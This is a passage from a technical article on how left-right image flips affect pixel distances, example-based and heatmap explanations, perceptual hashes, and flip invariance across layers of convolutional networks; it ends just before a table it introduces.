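# Image flips, pixel similarity and the choice of network layer for explanations

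## Three kinds of explanation, and what a flip should do to each

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label, such as "horse", usually with a probability. Most classifiers are now neural networks, which calculate the label using millions of adjustable numbers called parameters. An automatic procedure tunes these parameters on labelled pictures. A person can learn almost nothing from reading them about why a particular photograph was labelled "horse". Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies this problem, have therefore built methods that explain individual predictions. Several of these methods depend on how similar two images are, and the simplest way to measure that is to compare the images pixel by pixel.

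Flipping a photograph from left to right makes that comparison difficult. Suppose a classifier labels a photograph of a horse in a field "horse" and gives the mirror image the same label with the same probability, even though nearly every position in the picture now holds a different value. The explanations of the two labels should be related in some definite way.

### Images, layers and the flip

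To a computer, the photograph is a list of numbers in a fixed order, written here as x. A colour picture 224 pixels wide and 224 high has a red, a green and a blue value for every pixel, or 150,528 numbers in total. A neural network turns this list into a second list, the second into a third, and so on until it reaches the probabilities for each label. Each stage is a layer, and the list it computes for an image is the image's representation at that layer. Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, treat a representation as a function from images to vectors, written here as h(x). The raw pixels can be treated as layer zero, where h(x) = x, so the same procedure can compare images by their pixels or by their deep representations.

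The comparisons here mostly use two measures of similarity. The Euclidean distance between two lists is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between matching entries. The cosine is the sum of the products of matching entries, divided by the Euclidean lengths of both lists: cos(a, b) = a·b / (‖a‖‖b‖). It equals 1 when one list is a positive multiple of the other. For a toy image of two pixels, (3, 4), and a copy twice as bright, (6, 8), the distance is 5 and the cosine is 1, so a change in brightness can affect the distance but not the cosine. Pixel similarity means either measure taken at layer zero, with no model involved.

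A mirror flip moves pixel values around without changing them, so a row (a, b, c, d) becomes (d, c, b, a). Like any reordering, it can be written as a matrix P with a single 1 in each row and column and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying an image x by P gives the flipped image Px. Flipping twice restores the original, so PP = I, the identity matrix.

### Invariant and equivariant

A classifier f is invariant to the flip if

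f(Px) = f(x) for every image x.

Invariance must hold for every image, so a single horse photograph that keeps its label when flipped is consistent with invariance but far from enough to establish it.

Networks do not have this property automatically. A convolution, the basic operation of many image networks, slides a small grid of weights across the picture and records how well each patch matches the grid. A grid that matches a muzzle pointing right will generally match the same muzzle pointing left less well. *Use of symmetric kernels for convolutional neural networks* (2018) gives a way to guarantee the property. If every grid is its own mirror image, and the network ends by pooling its results over all positions, the class probabilities for x and Px are identical. The drawback is that a symmetric grid responds the same way to an edge that runs from dark to light and to its mirror image,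 which runs from light to dark.

The other route is augmentation, which means training a model on altered copies of its images that keep their labels. For example, the model trains on both the horse photograph and its mirror image, each labelled "horse". Augmentation pushes a model towards f(Px) = f(x) but doesn't guarantee exact equality, and the remaining difference matters more for explanations than one might expect.

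A representation is equivariant if flipping the image changes it in a fixed, predictable way: h(Px) = Mh(x), with the same matrix M for all images. Invariance is the special case in which M is the identity. Lenc and Vedaldi illustrate the general case with an older hand-designed representation, the histogram of oriented gradients, which divides a picture into cells and counts the edge directions in each. Flipping the picture makes the cells swap sides and, within each cell, swaps the counts for opposite slants. The flip keeps every number but moves it to a predictable new place, so the lists for the original and flipped pictures still differ when compared entry by entry.

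### The three kinds

Crabbé and van der Schaar (2023), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance*, divide explanations of a single prediction into three kinds and ask how each should behave when the model is invariant. We write e(x) for the explanation of the prediction on x.

An explanation by training examples names the training images most similar to, or most influential on, the case being explained. *Evaluation of Similarity-Based Explanations* (Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues, 2020) paraphrases the similarity version as a model pointing to "similar images I saw in the past". The method scores every training image for relevance to the horse photograph and shows the user the top scorer. Relevance can be measured by how close the two images are in their pixels, in their representations at the last hidden layer (the one just before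 the output), or in their representations at all hidden layers strung together. Influence functions instead estimate how much the model's loss on the photograph, its numerical penalty for error, would rise if a given training image had been absent from training. Under either approach, e(x) is a list with one score per training image. If the model treats the horse and its mirror image identically, both should get the same scores, e(Px) = e(x), and therefore the same training horses in the same order.

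A heatmap gives each pixel or region of the input a score for its importance to the prediction, which software can then display as a coloured overlay. Here the right behaviour is equivariance, with the flip itself as the matrix:

e(Px) = Pe(x).

If the horse's head accounted for the network's answer when the head was on the left of the image, it should still account for the answer after a flip moves it to the right. A heatmap that didn't move with the head would highlight grass instead.

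A concept-based explanation says which human-named properties a layer's representation contains: stripes, say, or a mane or a saddle. A researcher collects pictures with and without the property and fits a small classifier to their representations at the chosen layer. The explanation is then a list of yes-or-no entries, one per concept. Mirroring the photograph neither puts a saddle on the horse nor takes one off, so the list should stay as it was, again e(Px) = e(x). (A concept such as "facing left" is an obvious exception, and so is any picture whose meaning depends on left and right.)

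For the simplest heatmap, the expected behaviour can be proved. The gradient ∇f(x) gives the rate at which the model's output changes as each pixel changes. Differentiating both sides of f(Px) = f(x) with respect to x gives Pᵀ∇f(Px) = ∇f(x) by the chain rule, where Pᵀ is the transpose of P. Since PPᵀ = I for any reordering, multiplying both sides by P gives ∇f(Px) = P∇f(x). Crabbé and van der Schaar prove this for a wider class of symmetries. They extend it to heatmap methods that compare the picture with a reference image, provided the flip leaves the reference image unchanged. An all-black image meets this condition, but random noise generally does not.

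The proof differentiates the equality, so the equality must hold throughout a neighbourhood of x, not just at x. A network that returns 0.97 for both photographs may still respond quite differently to small changes in each. Crabbé and van der Schaar tracked a network that stayed almost invariant to rotations and reflections throughout its training, and found that the equivariance of its gradients still broke down.

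How much a heatmap suffers also depends on the method. *HiLRP* (2026) proposes a heatmap method for transformer networks and proves exact equivariance when the symmetry holds at every layer. It then tests a pretrained network where the symmetry holds only roughly, using image shifts instead of flips. The network's internal values drifted by 0.07, but the method's maps before and after the shift had a rank correlation of about 0.90, compared with 0.41 to 0.61 for a gradient map.

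Whether a flip changes an explanation by training examples or by concept depends largely on what the method computes the explanation from. If the explanation e(x) is a function of a representation h(x) alone, then an invariant layer, where h(Px) = h(x), guarantees that e(Px) = e(x). Layer zero gives no such guarantee, because there h(Px) = Px, which differs from x unless the photograph is symmetrical. An invariant layer is sufficient but not strictly necessary, because a concept classifier with suitably symmetrical weights could cancel the flip by itself, though ordinary fitting does not ensure such weights.

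Influence functions and other loss-based methods do not require choosing a layer. Crabbé and van der Schaar show that these methods are invariant whenever the model is. However, their proof treats the loss as a function of the parameters, so f(Px) = f(x) must hold at neighbouring parameter settings as well as at the trained one. A symmetrical architecture guarantees this, but augmentation does not, because it only affects which settings training arrives at.

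### Faithful or merely plausible

All of this assumes that the explanation describes the model. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish two qualities that researchers had often confused. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction. In their example, a judge sees a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's reasoning. If the explanation is convincing but unfaithful, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that people can't tell whether an explanation is faithful by inspecting it, because anyone who could would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation.

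*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two classifiers trained on the same public collection of 9,963 photographs, both accurate on horses. The heatmap for the neural network marked the horse and rider. The heatmap for the other classifier, an older type of model that uses Fisher vectors (statistical summaries of small image patches), marked the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a source tag that nobody had noticed. Cutting out the tag greatly weakened the second model's "horse" answer but left the network's virtually unchanged. Pasting the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the second model's answer from "car" to "horse". A heatmap of this model that marked the horse's head would have looked convincing but been wrong. If such a model still answered "horse" for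 a mirrored picture because of the tag, a faithful heatmap would mark the lower right corner.

An image can look like a convincing explanation even if no model was used to make it. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) compares the heatmaps of several common methods with the output of an edge detector, which traces outlines without access to the classifier or its training data, and the results look strikingly similar. Pixel similarity also ignores the model when it is used to pick training examples as explanations. As Hanawa and colleagues point out, it ranks the training images identically for a trained network and for one with random parameters, because it uses neither network. The nearest horse in pixel space may be pleasant to show a user, but it explains nothing about the classifier.

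An ordinary edge detector ignores the model, yet it satisfies e(Px) = Pe(x) perfectly, because the outline it traces of a mirrored horse is the mirrored outline. Similarly, an explanation that named the same training image for every input would be perfectly invariant. Correct behaviour under a flip is therefore necessary for a faithful explanation of an invariant model, but not sufficient. Jacovi and Goldberg make much the same point about the broader principle that similar inputs with similar outputs should receive similar explanations, which they consider more useful for disproving faithfulness than for proving it. They also want faithfulness treated as a matter of degree, which suits networks that are only nearly invariant and is one reason to score the agreement between two explanations instead of requiring them to be equal. A model's reasoning is still difficult to observe directly,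 and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes assessing faithfulness as a choice among proxies, each with its own assumptions.

A mismatch between the heatmaps before and after a flip may come from the explanation or from the model, and telling them apart requires a check on the model itself. In *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (2026), Jiao, Chen and colleagues observe that a model can keep its label after a flip or a rotation while switching to different evidence, for example from the horse to the fence behind it. A faithful heatmap should then change, and a method that smooths the change away hides a fact about the model. When Jiao, Chen and colleagues trained one network to use corresponding regions before and after such transformations, their measure of heatmap stability rose from 0.14 to 0.27 while accuracy fell by only 0.28 percentage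 points, so accuracy gives little sign of how consistently a model uses its evidence. Researchers nevertheless often reason from stable predictions to stable heatmaps. *DAVE* (2026), for example, filters out of its heatmaps whatever doesn't move with the picture, on the ground that networks usually recognise the same content after a small shift.

Pixel similarity doesn't use a model, so a shift in a model's evidence cannot explain why its results change after a flip. If it selects different training horses for a photograph and its mirror image, while the classifier treats the two alike, the comparison is at fault. This raises the mathematical question of why, and by how much, a flip changes pixel distances and rankings when it only reorders the pixels without changing their values. The harder, practical question is which layer's representation should replace the pixels, since that layer must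 be invariant to the flip and still hold enough detail to tell one horse from another.

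## What a mirror flip does to pixel distances and rankings

Any image is the sum of a part that a mirror flip leaves unchanged and a part that the flip turns into its negative. The distance between an image and its mirror image depends only on the size of the second part.

### The symmetric and antisymmetric parts

For an image x with mirror image Px, let

s = (x + Px)/2 and a = (x − Px)/2.

The symmetric part s is the average of the image and its mirror image. Each entry of the antisymmetric part a is half the difference between a pixel and the pixel at the mirrored position. The two parts add up to the image, x = s + a. Because flipping twice restores the image (PP = I), a flip leaves s unchanged and reverses the sign of a, so Px = s − a.

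Subtracting gives x − Px = 2a, and therefore

‖x − Px‖² = 4‖a‖².

The cosine takes one more step. Reordering two lists in the same way doesn't change their dot product, so s·a = (Ps)·(Pa) = s·(−a) = −(s·a), and only zero equals its own negative. Since s·a = 0, x and Px both have squared length ‖s‖² + ‖a‖², and their dot product is (s + a)·(s − a) = ‖s‖² − ‖a‖². Hence

cos(x, Px) = (‖s‖² − ‖a‖²) / (‖s‖² + ‖a‖²).

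A perfectly symmetrical picture has a = 0 and a cosine of 1. The cosine cannot fall below 0 because brightness values are never negative. It is 0 when every lit pixel has a black pixel opposite it, and a white horse in the left half of an otherwise black picture has a cosine close to 0. Strong light from one side also produces a large value of a, as does any off-centre subject against a contrasting background. A picture of a face looking straight at the camera or of a level sea horizon has a cosine close to 1.

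Flipping an image with fine texture can also produce a large pixel distance. The left and right halves of a photograph of grass look much alike, but a blade on the left rarely has a matching blade exactly opposite. If opposite pixels vary independently around the same mean with variance σ², the expected squared difference between them is 2σ² per pixel, the same as between two separate photographs of similar grass.

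An explanation by training examples also needs the distances from x to other images. If a training image z has parts s_z and a_z, then

‖x − z‖² = ‖s − s_z‖² + ‖a − a_z‖²,

‖Px − z‖² = ‖s − s_z‖² + ‖a + a_z‖².

Flipping the test image therefore adds 4a·a_z to its squared distance from z. The distance increases for training images with a similar left-right imbalance, decreases for those with the opposite imbalance, and stays the same for symmetrical ones. The ranking changes when these changes in distance are larger than the gaps between neighbouring images in the ranking.

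### Four pixels

In a simple example, each image is a single row of four pixels. The test image is t = [9, 5, 1, 1]. The training set contains its mirror image, A = [1, 1, 5, 9], which belongs to the same class, and B = [7, 5, 3, 1], which belongs to a different class. For a classifier that treats left and right alike, A is the obvious training example to show as an explanation.

The parts of t are s = [5, 3, 3, 5] and a = [4, 2, −2, −4], with squared lengths 68 and 40. The squared distance from t to A is 4 × 40 = 160, and the cosine is (68 − 40)/(68 + 40) = 0.259. t and B differ by only [2, 0, −2, 0], so the squared distance between them is 8.

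| Training image | Squared distance from t | Cosine with t | Cosine after subtracting the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, the mirror twin | 160 | 0.259 | −0.818 |
| B, from another class | 8 | 0.966 | 0.944 |

B is more similar to the test image in every column, so a search by pixel similarity selects the wrong image. Flipping the test image before the search makes it identical to A and raises its squared distance to B from 8 to 120. The search then selects A, so two orientations of the same picture receive explanations from different classes.

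The last column shows how average brightness can hide this damage. All three pictures have a mean of 4, and subtracting it lowers the cosine between t and A from 0.259 to −0.818. Reordering pixels doesn't change their mean, so the mean belongs entirely to the symmetric part. In t, it contributes 4 × 4² = 64 of the 68 in ‖s‖², and removing it gives a cosine of (4 − 40)/(4 + 40) = −0.818.

Adding 100 to every pixel leaves the distances and centred cosines unchanged but raises the plain cosine between t and its mirror twin A to 0.998. That looks like a near-perfect match, but A still ranks below B, whose plain cosine is now 0.9999. For a more realistic example, take a photograph with a mean of 120 on the usual scale from 0 to 255, a standard deviation of 60 and no correlation between pixels in mirrored positions. Its plain cosine with its mirror image is about 120²/(120² + 60²) = 0.8, and an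 unrelated photograph with the same mean and standard deviation would score about the same. Subtracting the mean reveals how poorly mirror images can match pixel by pixel, but B still ranks above A.

### What a linear model learns from flipped images

A classifier that uses raw pixels can still be invariant to flips. A linear model gives each class one weight per pixel and calculates a score w·x, usually plus a constant. Like an image, the weights split into a symmetric part w_s and an antisymmetric part w_a, so the score is w_s·s + w_a·a for the original and w_s·s − w_a·a for its mirror image. The two scores are equal for every image only if w_a = 0, that is, if the weights are symmetric.

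Augmentation with flips pushes the weights towards mirror symmetry. Let L(w) be the total loss of a logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, on a training set that contains every picture in both orientations with the same label. Mirroring the weights swaps the scores within each pair, because w·Px = (Pw)·x, where P is the mirror flip, so L(Pw) = L(w). The loss is also convex, so its value at the average of two weight settings is no higher than the average of their losses. The average of w and Pw is the symmetric part w_s, so L(w_s) ≤ L(w), which means that deleting the antisymmetric part w_a never makes the fit worse. If training also includes the common penalty on ‖w‖², deleting w_a lowers the total unless w_a is already zero, so the best weights are exactly symmetrical. Training that flips pictures at random and stops early will only come close to this symmetry.

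The classic picture of the result comes from Stanford's CS231n course on image recognition. *CS231n Notes 1 2 Linear Classification* (2017) describes the weights for each class as a template that the classifier compares with the image by a dot product, much like a nearest-neighbour search with one learned image per class. The horse template appears to have two heads because the data contain horses facing left and right. The data were ordinary photographs, and adding flipped copies would make the mixture exactly even. Johnson (2019) uses the same horse in lecture slides at the University of Michigan to show that a single template cannot capture several distinct appearances of a class.

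A linear model with symmetrical weights uses only s, so it cannot separate t = [9, 5, 1, 1] from [9, 1, 5, 1], which has the same symmetric part but is neither t nor its mirror image. (A network with hidden layers can be invariant without this loss.) But s is often enough. For example, the weights [1, −1, −1, 1] give t and A a score of 4 and B a score of 0, so a cut-off of 2 classifies all three correctly. Pixel similarity would still select B to explain this model's output for t.

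### Shifts, crops and rotations

A flip moves each pixel by twice its distance from the vertical centre line. In a picture 224 pixels wide, the average move is 112 pixels, half the width. Smaller edits move the content much less. Trimming 5% from each side and enlarging the rest to the original size shifts content by at most about 11 pixels horizontally, and a 5° rotation moves a point 100 pixels from the centre by about 9. Neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to have similar values, so small movements usually change the pixel values at each position less than a flip does, except around sharp edges and fine texture.

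Unlike a flip, a shift, crop or rotation can be small or large, so the pixel distance from the original can grow with the size of the change. In *Efficient Pattern Recognition Using a New Transformation Distance*, Simard, Le Cun and Denker moved a handwritten "3" across a grid of 16 by 16 pixels and found that its Euclidean distance from the original at first grew in proportion to the shift.

Even a small edit can change a ranking if a wrong image is close enough. Moving t one place to the right and repeating its first pixel to fill the gap gives [9, 9, 5, 1]. Its squared distance from t is 32, which is a fifth of the squared distance for the flip but four times that for B. Simard and colleagues give an example in which a handwritten "9" is closer to a "4" than to another "9" that differs in rotation and line thickness. A lecture by Maji (2026) at the University of Massachusetts shows three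 differently altered copies of one image, all at the same Euclidean distance from the original, so the distance alone isn't enough to identify what changed.

Researchers have tested perceptual hashes on a large scale. These are short strings of bits that software computes from a picture's appearance, and they serve as fingerprints because slightly altered copies should get nearly the same string. Facebook's *Open-Sourcing Photo- and Video-Matching Technology to Make the Internet Safer* (2019) describes fingerprinting terrorist propaganda after removing it, and notes that companies can share fingerprints more easily than files. In *Hamming Distributions of Popular Perceptual Hashing Techniques*, McKeown and Buchanan (2022) altered 250,000 photographs and measured the average fraction of bits that changed. They also compared the fingerprints of unrelated photographs, which should differ in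 about half their bits by chance.

| Fingerprint | Mirrored copy | 5% cropped from each side | Enlarged by half | Unrelated photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDQ (Facebook) | 0.498 | 0.326 | 0.024 | 0.500 |
| pHash | 0.490 | 0.169 | 0.002 | 0.490 |
| Blockhash | 0.445 | 0.167 | 0.001 | 0.492 |
| NeuralHash (Apple) | 0.282 | 0.061 | 0.004 | 0.497 |

McKeown and Buchanan describe their mirroring as a flip on the "x-axis", which could mean top to bottom. If so, the same decomposition applies, but P exchanges rows instead of columns. For PDQ and pHash, the mirrored copy is on average no closer to the original than a random photograph is. Blockhash works from the average brightness of blocks, and its distances for mirrored copies ranged from 0 to 1. This fits the algebra, since a symmetrical picture should keep every bit, while one that is light on one side of the mirror line and dark on the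 other should reverse them all.

These fingerprints summarize an image, so the distances between them are not pixel distances, but they show that making a picture coarser does little to reduce the effect of a flip. PDQ and pHash keep only broad patterns of light and dark, so enlarging a picture barely affects them, but a flip still moves a horse from the left of a blurred photograph to the right. NeuralHash, which uses a neural network, does better on mirrored copies, although its average distance for them is more than four times its average for crops.

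### Comparing both orientations

The most direct fix is to compare each training image with both x and Px and keep the better match. In the four-pixel example, A matches Pt exactly and now scores a cosine of 1. B keeps its score of 0.966, because its cosine with Pt is only 0.378. The search therefore selects A. Flipping the test image first doesn't change the scores, since it only swaps the order of the two comparisons.

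In terms of the two parts, the better squared distance is

‖s − s_z‖² + ‖a‖² + ‖a_z‖² − 2|a·a_z|.

The absolute value removes the direction of the left-right imbalance but keeps its shape. Averaging the two cosines would also give a flip-invariant score, but it would discard the antisymmetric part from the comparison. A would then score 0.630 and B 0.672, so B would again rank above A.

Comparing both orientations and keeping the better match doubles the number of comparisons and makes every unrelated training image more likely to score well by accident. It also ignores orientation where it matters. In many typefaces a mirrored "b" is a "d", and this search would treat them as the same letter.

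The repair covers only flips. An image that is both flipped and shifted sideways by ten pixels needs its own comparison. With two orientations, 21 horizontal shifts and 21 vertical shifts, each training image already needs 882 comparisons.

### Tangent distance for small deformations

*Transformation invariance in pattern recognition* (Simard, Le Cun and colleagues, 1998) discusses the general form of this search, which deforms each stored example to fit the new picture as closely as possible. Someone must list the permitted deformations in advance, and finding the best one often takes a great deal of computation and is unreliable. As a digit slides upwards, a single pixel may switch between white and black several times, so the shifted copies trace a winding curve through the space of pixel values. A search along this curve can stop at a match that is only locally the best.

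Tangent distance replaces the curve with a straight line. For horizontal shifts, software moves the image x very slightly, subtracts the original and divides by the size of the move. The result is a tangent vector v_x, and x + αv_x approximates the image after a small shift of size α. Doing the same for a stored image z gives a line through each picture, and the tangent distance is the smallest gap between the two lines:

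D(x, z) = min over α and β of ‖(x + αv_x) − (z + βv_z)‖.

Simard, Le Cun and Denker square the gap, which doesn't affect the ranking. Each further deformation adds a tangent vector, which turns the lines into planes. Finding the smallest gap is still an ordinary least-squares problem with an exact solution.

The tangent distance experiments on handwritten digits used seven deformations: horizontal and vertical shifts, rotation, scaling, two forms of squeezing and shearing, and a change of line thickness. Each of 2,007 test images of postal digits was given the label of the nearest of 9,709 stored examples. The error rate was 5.9% with Euclidean distance and 2.6% with tangent distance. Two members of the team labelled the test set by hand and disagreed on 2.5% of it. In a separate demonstration, tangent distance stayed very small for shifts of up to two pixels. Blurring the images extends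 that range but can erase features that distinguish one digit from another.

The limited range is partly deliberate, since a digit classifier should tolerate slight rotations but not ones large enough to turn a "6" into a "9". Speed is a bigger drawback. With seven tangent vectors for each image, the main term in the operation count is 64 multiplications per pixel, compared with one for Euclidean distance. Simard and colleagues therefore used Euclidean distance to pick the 100 nearest stored examples and computed tangent distances only for those.

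Tangent distance does not cover flips, because it requires a deformation that varies smoothly from no change. Squeezing a picture horizontally to zero width and then stretching it out in reverse would flip it gradually, but the straight-line approximation is useless long before the width reaches zero. Software can instead compute the tangent distance to both x and its mirror image Px and keep the smaller. The preliminary Euclidean search would also have to use both orientations, or it might discard a mirrored match before the tangent calculation begins.

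### Fingerprints for every orientation

PDQ can compare orientations with less computation. According to documentation on pkg.go.dev, a site for Go software packages, the program smooths the picture and reduces it to 64 by 64 grey pixels. It then applies a discrete cosine transform, which expresses the picture as a sum of wave patterns from coarse to fine. It keeps 16 by 16 coefficients for coarse patterns and records one bit for each, showing whether it is above or below their median. *PDQ & TMK + PDQF* (Dalins, Wilson and Boudry, 2019) reports that PDQ's developers regard two pictures as a confident match if 30 or fewer of their 256 bits differ.

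The waves running across the picture are alternately symmetric and antisymmetric about its centre, so the transform separates s from a. docs.rs' *pdqhash 0.1.1*, which documents an independent version of PDQ, gives the corresponding rule for a mirror image, which is to negate alternate columns of coefficients, or 128 of the 256. If the median is close to zero, each sign change usually reverses the corresponding bit, so the fingerprint differs from the original by about 128 bits. Two unrelated fingerprints also differ by about 128 bits on average, which would explain the 0.498 that McKeown and Buchanan measured. Unlike the differences between unrelated photographs, however, the changes caused by a flip are predictable.

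Software can therefore compute the mirrored fingerprint by changing signs, without processing the picture again. The Python package *pdqhash-python*, available on PyPI, returns eight fingerprints in one call, covering four quarter-turn rotations, each with and without a flip. A mirrored copy should closely match one of the eight.

If an unrelated picture has a small probability p of falling within the matching threshold, checking eight fingerprints raises the chance of an accidental match to nearly 8p. Dalins and colleagues, who tested PDQ on 225,887 images from Australian police investigations, warned that the additional fingerprints would slow queries and produce more false positives. Their tests did not include flips, but they showed that the additional fingerprints help little with other edits. Cropping less than 5% of a picture could push the single fingerprint beyond the threshold.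 With the additional fingerprints, the closest match to a cropped copy still differed by about 57 bits on average, nearly twice the threshold.

Instead of storing all eight fingerprints, a program can use a fixed rule to choose one. The Python library DataEval calculates a fingerprint for each of the eight orientations and keeps whichever comes first in alphabetical order, so every orientation of a picture leads to the same choice. McKeown and Buchanan point to a similar method in ForBild, which turns every picture so that its darkest corner is in the same place, and suggest adapting it to mirrored images. Such rules can fail after a slight edit, which may change which fingerprint comes first or which corner is darkest, so that two near-identical pictures end up in different orientations.

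A fingerprint that ignores position needs no list of orientations. A flip doesn't change how much of a picture is green, so a fingerprint of the picture's overall colour distribution stays the same. McKeown and Buchanan tested one such fingerprint, ColourHash, on about a million photographs. Three of its values were each shared by more than 20,000 photographs, so it would be little use for finding the one training image that resembles a given horse.

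### The model is still missing

*Obtaining Example-Based Explanations from Deep Neural Networks* (Dong, Boström and colleagues, 2025) describes nearest neighbours as a straightforward way to explain a prediction by training examples, but says that relying on raw data limits the method when the task depends on features such as edges and textures. Even with added orientations or deformations, the comparison does not take into account which features a particular classifier uses.

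For the four-pixel pictures, the linear model with weights [1, −1, −1, 1] gives t and A the same score, and comparing both orientations correctly selects A. A model with weights [1, 0, 0, −1] measures whether the left end is brighter than the right, and it scores t at 8, B at 6 and A at −8. If its label depends on the sign of the score, t and B get one label and A gets the other. B is then the more relevant training example, but comparing both orientations still selects A.

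## Where flip invariance arises inside a network

Comparing images by their activations in one of the classifier's layers, instead of by their pixels, takes the model into account, but a flip may change those activations as much as it changes the pixels. Convolution alone does not make a network invariant to flips, so the network has to learn features for both orientations and then combine them, which can happen as late as the last step.

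### Mirrored filters

A convolution's filter is a small grid of weights. For a row of pixels x and a filter k with two weights, the output at position i is k₁xᵢ + k₂xᵢ₊₁. Shifting the picture one place to the right shifts the outputs the same way, except near the picture's borders. A flip, however, reverses the pixels within each patch as well as the order of the patches. The filter [1, −1] subtracts the right pixel from the left, so its output is positive where brightness falls from left to right. In the mirror image, brightness rises at the same edge, so the output there is negative.

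If k∗x stands for the outputs of k at all positions and k̃ for the mirrored filter, then

k∗(Px) = P(k̃∗x),

where the P on the right reverses the row of outputs. In other words, filtering the mirror image with k gives the same numbers as filtering the original with k̃, in reverse order.

The outputs of one filter over all positions form a channel. If a layer contains both a filter k and its mirror image k̃, a flip swaps their two channels and reverses the positions within each. This reordering is the same for every image, so the layer is equivariant. A filter that is its own mirror image needs no second filter, because a flip only reverses the positions within its channel. Bruintjes, Motyka and van Gemert (2023), in *What Affects Learned Equivariance in Deep Image Recognition Models?*, likewise distinguish two ways for a network to learn equivariance, through single invariant features or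 through groups of features that exchange roles.

The next layer has to treat the swapped channels consistently. According to *Investigating how ReLU-networks encode symmetries* (Bökman and Kahl, 2023), this means that mirroring all of a layer's filters must have the same effect as reordering its input and output channels. A later layer can then add the two channels in each swapped pair with equal weight, so the sum is the same whichever channel responded.

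### The four pixels in a small network

A network with two filters can show each step on the four-pixel images t, A (the mirror twin of t) and B (from another class). One filter, [1, −1], detects a fall in brightness from left to right, and the other, [−1, 1], detects a rise. The network sets negative outputs to zero with a common function called ReLU, then takes the maximum of each channel over all positions (a form of pooling) and adds the two channels.

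| Stage | t | A | B | Squared distance, t to A | Squared distance, t to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | [9, 5, 1, 1] | [1, 1, 5, 9] | [7, 5, 3, 1] | 160 | 8 |
| Fall channel; rise channel | [4, 4, 0]; [0, 0, 0] | [0, 0, 0]; [0, 4, 4] | [2, 2, 2]; [0, 0, 0] | 64 | 12 |
| Maximum over positions | (4, 0) | (0, 4) | (2, 0) | 32 | 4 |
| Sum of the two channels | 4 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 4 |

B is nearer to t than A is in every row except the last. Only the summed layer is invariant to flips. The pooled layer is equivariant, because a flip turns (4, 0) into (0, 4), and a nearest-neighbour search measures that swap as a large difference.

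Pooling and adding are both necessary here. Adding the channels without taking the maximum gives [4, 4, 0] for t, [0, 4, 4] for A and [2, 2, 2] for B. The features of t and A now match but are in different positions, so B is still nearer to t, with a squared distance of 12 compared with 32 for A.

The sum and difference of the two pooled channels play the same roles as the symmetric and antisymmetric parts of an image. They are 4 and 4 for t, and 4 and −4 for A, so a flip preserves the sum and reverses the sign of the difference. Keeping only the sum loses information. The zigzag [5, 3, 5, 3] has a steepest fall of 2 and a steepest rise of 2, so its sum is also 4 and the summed layer gives it the same output as t. A layer that also kept the absolute value of the difference would give (4, 4) for t and A, (2, 2) for B and (4, 0) for the zigzag. It would be just as invariant, but would distinguish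 B and the zigzag from each other and from t and A.

Now suppose the sum is the network's output score. The pooled layer is then the last hidden layer, a common choice for finding similar training examples. The classifier gives t and A the same score, but a search in its last hidden layer returns B. An invariant prediction therefore doesn't guarantee that any layer before the output is invariant.

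### Augmentation acts on the output

Training with flipped copies penalizes the network only when its output disagrees with the label. The penalty does not depend on whether the network merges its mirrored features in the second layer, merges them in the last layer, or produces the right output in some other way.

Bökman and Kahl describe a case in which a network doesn't need mirrored features. If every training picture contains a shape and its mirror image, a filter for one orientation is enough to recognize the shape, and the output is invariant on such pictures. The network would fail on a picture that contained the shape in only one orientation.

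They nevertheless conjecture that most convolutional networks trained on flipped pictures come close to having mirrored filters in every layer. If a second network starts with the mirrored filters of the first and sees the mirrored training pictures in the same order, it will end up as an exact mirror copy of the first. This copy is just as likely an outcome of training. Entezari and colleagues had earlier conjectured that two networks trained on the same data usually differ mainly in the order of their channels. If that is right, reordering the first network's channels should nearly turn it into its own mirror copy, which is the condition for mirrored filters.

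### Evidence from convolutional networks

The most detailed evidence on flips is older and comes from networks now well behind the state of the art. Lenc and Vedaldi studied the five convolutional layers of AlexNet, an early deep network trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. For each layer, they fitted a map that predicts the representation of the flipped picture from that of the original. The map first moves each position to its mirrored place and then mixes the channels. They counted a channel as approximately invariant if it could serve as its own prediction, and added channels to the count as long as classification got no more than 5% worse.

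| Layer | Invariant channels, left-right flip | Invariant channels, top-bottom flip |
|---|---|---|
| Conv1 | 54% | 55% |
| Conv2 | 51% | 18% |
| Conv3 | 62% | 34% |
| Conv4 | 89% | 32% |
| Conv5 | 99.6% | 18% |

The left-right column is probably the best support for using a deeper layer, although even there the share of invariant channels dips at the second layer. The top-bottom column is evidence against depth as a general remedy, because the fifth layer of AlexNet has a much smaller share of invariant channels than the first. The number of layers matters less than what the network has to be invariant to, and AlexNet did not see upside-down pictures in training.

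The 99.6% was calculated using a map that moves the positions before it compares the channels. A channel that responds to a horse's head on the left of the original and on the right of the mirror image therefore counts as invariant, even though the two full lists of activations differ entry by entry. In the four-pixel network, this corresponds to the stage where the channels match but their positions do not. To benefit from the invariance, a search in Conv5 would need to pool over positions or line up the mirrored positions. *Invariance Measures for Neural Networks* (2023) adds that the method requires a separate optimization and that its results are not simple to interpret.

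Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (*Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, 2020) looked for mirrored features directly in InceptionV1, another ImageNet network. Rotated copies of a feature, such as curve detectors at different angles, are common in its early layers. Mirrored pairs become common in the middle layers and include detectors for dog snouts and for a human beside an animal. In one case, the network combines detectors for left-facing and right-facing dog heads into one that responds to both, and the weights leading from the two are mirror images of each other. This is the same mechanism as adding the fall and rise channels. The evidence is qualitative, and some families of features are missing transformed copies.

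Bökman and Kahl tested whole networks by mirroring every filter, reordering the channels to match the original as closely as possible, and averaging the weights of the two versions. If a network has mirrored filters throughout, averaging should barely reduce its accuracy. They also measured an invariance error, the distance between the outputs for x and Px divided by the average length of the two outputs. The VGG11 networks in the table were trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, and the larger ResNet50 networks on ImageNet.

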